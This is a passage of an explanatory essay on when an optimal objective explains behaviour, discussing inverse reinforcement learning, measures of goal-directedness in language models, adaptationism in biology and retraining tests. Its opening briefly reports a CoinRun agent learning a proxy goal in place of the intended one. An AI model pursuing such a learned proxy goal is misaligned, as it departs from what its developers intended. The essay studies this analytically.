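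Developers can sometimes avoid relying on such a claim by changing the training conditions. If the coin appeared in different places on enough CoinRun training levels, an agent that always ran to the end would lose reward, so the objective would favour going to the coin. But if every coin in training were yellow, the reward still wouldn't determine whether the agent had learned to seek coins or yellow objects.

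## Deciding whether a match with an optimum is an explanation

A stone on the ground behaves optimally if the objective is to stay where it is. Nobody would explain its stillness that way, so matching an optimum isn't enough for an explanation. Critics of optimality explanations mainly object that any behaviour is optimal for some objective, that a theorist can choose the objective and the limits to fit the behaviour, and that an optimum doesn't seem to cause anything.

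### Inferring goals from behaviour

Any behaviour is optimal for some reward function. A policy, however foolish, is optimal if the reward is 1 for whatever it does in each situation and 0 for everything else.

This is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour instead of finding a policy for a given reward. A common version assumes that people choose each option with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where a higher β means that they pick the better option more reliably. If someone chooses coffee over tea on 80 per cent of mornings, coffee is four times as probable as tea, so

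β × (reward of coffee − reward of tea) = log 4 = 1.39

The choices determine only the product of β and the difference in reward. If β is 1, coffee is worth 1.39 more than tea, and if β is 0.5, it is worth 2.77 more. If β is −1, tea is worth 1.39 more, and the person tends to pick the worse drink.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this result. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever procedure turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two, since a planner can ignore the reward altogether. An agent that always picks coffee therefore fits at least three accounts:

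| Account | Reward of coffee (tea is 0) | Choice if coffee's reward falls by 2 | Choice if coffee's reward rises by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the drink with the highest reward | 1 | Tea | Coffee |
| Picks the drink with the lowest reward | −1 | Coffee | Tea |
| Picks coffee out of habit | 0 | Coffee | Coffee |

The last two columns suggest a way to tell the accounts apart, but it works only if we know whether a change raises or lowers the reward. Suppose the agent switches to tea when the coffee turns bitter. It could be maximising a reward that bitterness lowers or minimising one that bitterness raises. Observing more of its behaviour doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already assumes that the observer knows what the agent does in every situation.

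Preferring the simplest account doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces an account. An account that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy. Each account in the table is only slightly longer than the policy, because a program can build it from the policy with a line or two of extra code. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds very little length, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposites.

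A realistic account of a person is probably much longer, since it has to describe their biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim about length as a conjecture, because nobody has precisely defined a realistic account.

A machine that tries to help could do harm because of this ambiguity. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, serving coffee to someone who wants tea can lose 2 points compared with the best choice. Serving each drink half the time limits the average loss to 1, and no policy can guarantee a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires assumptions that can't come from observation, such as that people usually choose what they like.

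A trained model's training program contains the reward and the procedure for increasing it, neither of which we can see when we observe a person. If training gave 1 point for coffee and 0 for tea, we know that picking coffee was the target and that training maximized the reward rather than minimizing it. This answers the objection for explanations that cite the training objective. But the trained agent may still have learned a different goal, as the CoinRun agent did.

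### Separating goals from habits

Psychologists who study animals often use outcome devaluation to separate goals from habits. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured liquid food. Before a test without rewards, they had 45 minutes to fill up on either the flavour they had earned or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned, as one would expect if they had been pressing to get that flavour, whereas a habit would have continued regardless.

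The devaluation test works only if it reduces the outcome's value enough. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits. Another test reverses the effect of the action, so that responding prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report its failure in their title, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

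Similar tests can help with trained agents. Suppose that in a robot's training, the coffee button was always on the left and the tea button on the right. If someone swaps the buttons and the robot can read the labels, a robot that seeks coffee will press the button on the right, while one with a habit of pressing left will get tea.

### Measures of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure based on prediction. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), and it gives the improvement in predictions from assuming that the agent has a particular goal:

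MEG = average of log(probability predicted from the goal) − log(probability under random choice)

For a single decision, the predicted probabilities are again proportional to exp(β × utility), with β set to the value that fits best. In the paper's example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting prediction gives a move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average log probability is −0.50 for this prediction and −0.69 for random choice, and the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the highest possible with two options.

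A mouse that always goes left has an MEG of 0 for cheese. It finds the cheese half the time, so assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help predict its actions. But its MEG for going left is 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy gets the highest score for its own actions if the range of possible goals is broad enough. MEG is therefore informative only if the proposed goal concerns some outcome beyond the actions themselves. MEG also gives the same score to an agent that always seeks an outcome and one that always avoids it, although MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a sign to distinguish the two.

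In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues expanded the goal from one square to as many as four and measured an optimal policy's MEG for the true reward each time. MEG fell as the goal became easier to reach, because more policies would have done well. Similarly, if most behaviours would come close to the optimum, a close match is weak evidence that the objective produced the behaviour.

When they also used a neural network to search for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed high. The optimal policies went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal that included only those squares explained the behaviour better than the true reward did. Someone who inferred the reward from the best fit would have got it wrong.

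A poor result may also come from a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model with the best performance its own skills would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score)/(achievable score − random score)

In one task, a language model took noisy measurements of some blocks and tried to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The researchers had separately tested how accurately the model measured a block when that was its only task. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the model's measuring skill would allow an average of 18, and its towers average 17. Its goal-directedness is then (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or two thirds. Most of the models tested, which included GPT-4o, scored below 1 on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements.

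### Beliefs as well as goals

An agent that makes a mistake may be pursuing its goal with false beliefs. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate small grids. They used probes to read a map of each grid from the model's activations. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the recovered map.

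This is weaker evidence than it sounds. In an open grid with the goal diagonally ahead, two of the four moves are optimal, so a random move would often count as optimal even on an inaccurate map. Overall, about 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the recovered maps, compared with 87 per cent on the real grids, so the recovered maps predicted its moves less well. Changing activations at single layers didn't change the model's choices, so the researchers could not show that the model uses the map.

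In a simpler and more revealing experiment, Arghal and colleagues placed a key in a grid with no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The goal in the prompt explains most of the model's moves, but these errors seem to come from its earlier training.

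Even an agent with a known goal can be unpredictable if its beliefs are unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives an example in which an AI chooses between two treatments. In its training environment, treatment A has a good outcome for 40 per cent of patients and treatment B for 60 per cent. The AI then has to choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. One internal model that fits the training environment perfectly predicts success rates for these patients of 20 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B. Another that fits equally well predicts 80 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B. The AI's earlier behaviour can't show which model it has, so we can't use that behaviour to predict which treatment it will choose.

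Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. In their view, a measure shows only how well a researcher's chosen model fits the animal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier could not tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence that a network's goals can't be detected, because the classifier had no access to the networks' activations.

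Their philosophical point is serious for agents with unknown objectives. Explaining a trained model by optimality requires a weaker claim, because the training objective is known and the explanation doesn't depend on the model having any goal.

### Objectives and limits chosen to fit

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused many of their colleagues of adaptationism, the habit of explaining every trait as the best solution to some problem. Their essay, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, begins with the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the curved triangular spaces between the arches under the dome. Spandrels appear whenever a builder puts a dome on rounded arches, but mosaics fill these so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the arches around the mosaics.

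Gould and Lewontin complained that if one story about a trait's purpose failed, adaptationists tried another. They also argued that a trait's present use may not explain its origin. *Tyrannosaurus* may have found a use for its tiny front legs, but that wouldn't explain why they became so small.

Trying one objective after another makes an accidental match likely. If a theorist tries 20 wrong objectives, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of fitting the data, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

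*Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008) replies that biologists seldom use optimality models to make such strong claims. More often, they claim only that a model accurately represents the part natural selection played. The corresponding claim in machine learning would be that the loss helped produce a behaviour, along with the network's design and the course of training. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it could fit almost any result unless the researcher also measures how much the loss contributed.

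Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made a similar complaint about psychology in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012). They argued that theorists can adjust a model's prior, utilities and assumptions about the evidence after seeing the results, and that non-Bayesian models often fit the data equally well.

Suppose people estimate a journey time from an unreliable traffic report. They answer 44 minutes when the report gives 50, and 14 minutes when it gives 10. If the prior and the errors in the report both follow bell curves, the best estimate is a weighted average of the report and the prior mean. A prior mean of 26 and a weight of 0.75 on the report reproduce both answers. But the prior mean and the weight are both adjustable, so they could have been chosen to fit almost any two answers. A person who took three quarters of the reported time and added 6.5 minutes would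 also give the same answers.

Changing the reliability of the report would distinguish the Bayesian explanation from the fixed rule. A weight of 0.75 on the report implies that the prior variance is three times the variance of the report's errors. If the error variance doubles and people know it, the best weight falls to 3/(3 + 2), or 0.6. The Bayesian model then predicts 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 26 = 40.4 minutes for a report of 50, while the fixed rule still gives 44. The theorist can also check the prior by finding out whether journeys on that road average 26 minutes.

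Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater, Dennis Norris and Alexandre Pouget replied to Bowers and Davis in the same year. They said that Bayesian modellers rarely claim that people are optimal, and instead use the models to understand the problems people face. They also said that critics should compare the approach with specific alternatives. Bowers and Davis answered that many papers did seem to claim near-optimal performance, and that the value of the weaker claim was unclear. The reply by Griffiths and his colleagues is a reasonable defence of Bayesian modelling as a way of developing theories. It doesn't defend a particular model whose prior someone has chosen to fit the answers, which still needs a test like the one with the traffic report.

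Machine learning researchers have less freedom, since the code specifies the loss. Feder and Urbanke also knew the prior and derived their predictions in advance. But a theorist can still choose between the population optimum and the empirical optimum, or add a limit to improve a poor fit. Everitt and colleagues guarded against this in their block experiment by measuring the model's skill at one task and using it to calculate the best possible performance at another.

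### Whether an optimum has to be a cause

The number 30 doesn't appear in the journey model's training program until the weight approaches it, so one might doubt whether the optimum explains anything that the individual steps of gradient descent don't.

Rice argues that an optimality model can explain without representing causes accurately. Parker's model of dung flies, for example, falsely assumes an infinite population and offspring that inherit traits perfectly, which removes the effects of chance and genetics from the calculation. For Rice, such a model explains if it accurately represents the relevant constraints and trade-offs and gives good grounds for expecting the population to reach the optimum. Leaving out the causal history can even improve the explanation, because it shows the result would have been the same under many different histories.

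Potochnik (2007), in *Optimality Modeling and Explanatory Generality*, agrees that leaving out details can improve an explanation, but considers optimality explanations causal. They describe natural selection, which is a real cause, and omit others such as genetics. To guard against leaving out too much, she requires that adding any further cause should barely change the probability of the outcome:

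P(outcome | cited causes) ≈ P(outcome | cited causes and any other cause)

Selection might favour one trait while a lack of genetic variation leaves a population with another. An explanation based only on selection would then fail.

The same test applies to the journey model. Suppose the cited causes are the squared loss, the data and a long run of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1. Each step multiplies the weight's distance from 30 by 1 − 2 × 0.1, or 0.8, so the starting weight barely affects the final prediction and the explanation can omit it. The explanation must include the step size, because a step size of 1.1 would multiply the distance by −1.2, moving the weight further from 30 each time. For the model with two weights and one training example, the explanation would also have to include the starting weights.

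The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver (2011) set a stricter condition. They hold that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism behind it, and the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations in that mechanism. An optimality explanation can come close to meeting this condition for training, since a computer stores and updates the weights, losses and slopes. It doesn't meet the condition for the finished network, because the target doesn't specify how the network calculates its answers. Their condition is therefore a good reason not to use a target as an account of a network's internal steps, but it doesn't rule out using one to explain why training produced the network's behaviour.

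Buijsman's *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* argues that trained models are abstract mathematical objects and therefore have no causes in the strict sense. A chip running a model is a causal process, but the model is the function that the chip calculates. One can still explain the function by showing how it depends on the data and the training procedure. For example, some face recognition systems were much less accurate for people with darker skin because most faces in the training data were lighter-skinned. Making the data more representative greatly reduced the difference in accuracy.

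Dependence alone doesn't show which of two facts explains the other. Someone who knew the finished model and every detail of its training might be able to work out the training data, but the model doesn't explain the data. Buijsman argues that the data explain the model because the program has to read the data before it can produce the model.

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, classifies explanations by what they explain and what they use to explain it. One type uses the model and the training procedure to explain the learned function. He points out that people affected by a decision may need this type of explanation even if they aren't interested in how the network works internally. Kasirzadeh's proposal that the choice of loss partly explains Nora's rejection fits this type.

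An explanation that cites the squared loss implies that a different loss would have led to different behaviour, whether we call the relation between loss and behaviour causal or mathematical.

### Retraining as a test

Biologists can rarely test directly whether an optimum explains the behaviour that matches it. Parker had to assume that selection favours more eggs fertilised per minute, and nobody can rerun the evolution of dung flies under a different objective. Machine learning researchers can test the explanation by retraining the model under a different objective.

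On the road that takes 10, 20 or 50 minutes, replacing squared loss with absolute loss should move the prediction from 25 minutes to 20. The prediction has to move to that new target, not merely change, because almost any edit to a training program can affect the result.

A good control is to change the loss without changing the target. If a model predicts the probability of a jam and jams occur on 40 per cent of days, squared loss and log loss both have a target of 0.4, so switching between them should barely change the prediction. If the prediction changes more than that, the cause must be something other than the target, such as how quickly each loss trains the network.

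Buijsman's chapter includes a more ambitious explanation that would benefit from such a test. According to information bottleneck theory, deep networks generalise well because they come close to the best possible trade-off between predicting the output and compressing information about the input. Buijsman says this implies that networks would overfit much more without the compression that occurs late in training. One could try to prevent the compression and check whether they overfit more.

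Retraining isn't always possible, because large language models are expensive to train and outsiders often don't know the data or rewards a company used. Researchers can experiment on smaller models instead, but a larger one may respond differently to the same change. Retraining the model itself shows how the objective affects what the model learns, but not whether an agent's behaviour outside training comes from a goal or a habit, so the swapped coffee buttons are still useful.

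### A list of checks

These checks apply to any proposed optimality explanation:

1. Write down the objective, the data and the limits before comparing the target with the behaviour, and record where each came from.
2. Work out how many other behaviours would do about as well. The more there are, the less a match shows.
3. Find a rival that doesn't rely on the optimum, such as a habit or a fixed rule. Give it as many adjustable numbers as the optimality model has, and test both where their predictions differ.
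4. Measure each limit on a task other than the one in question.
5. Give a reason to expect training to reach the target, and include the step size or the starting weights if they affect the result.
6. Change the objective, retrain, and see whether the behaviour moves to the new target. Then make a change that leaves the target alone, and see whether the behaviour stays the same.
7. Look for separate evidence before drawing conclusions about the network's internal steps or an agent's goals.
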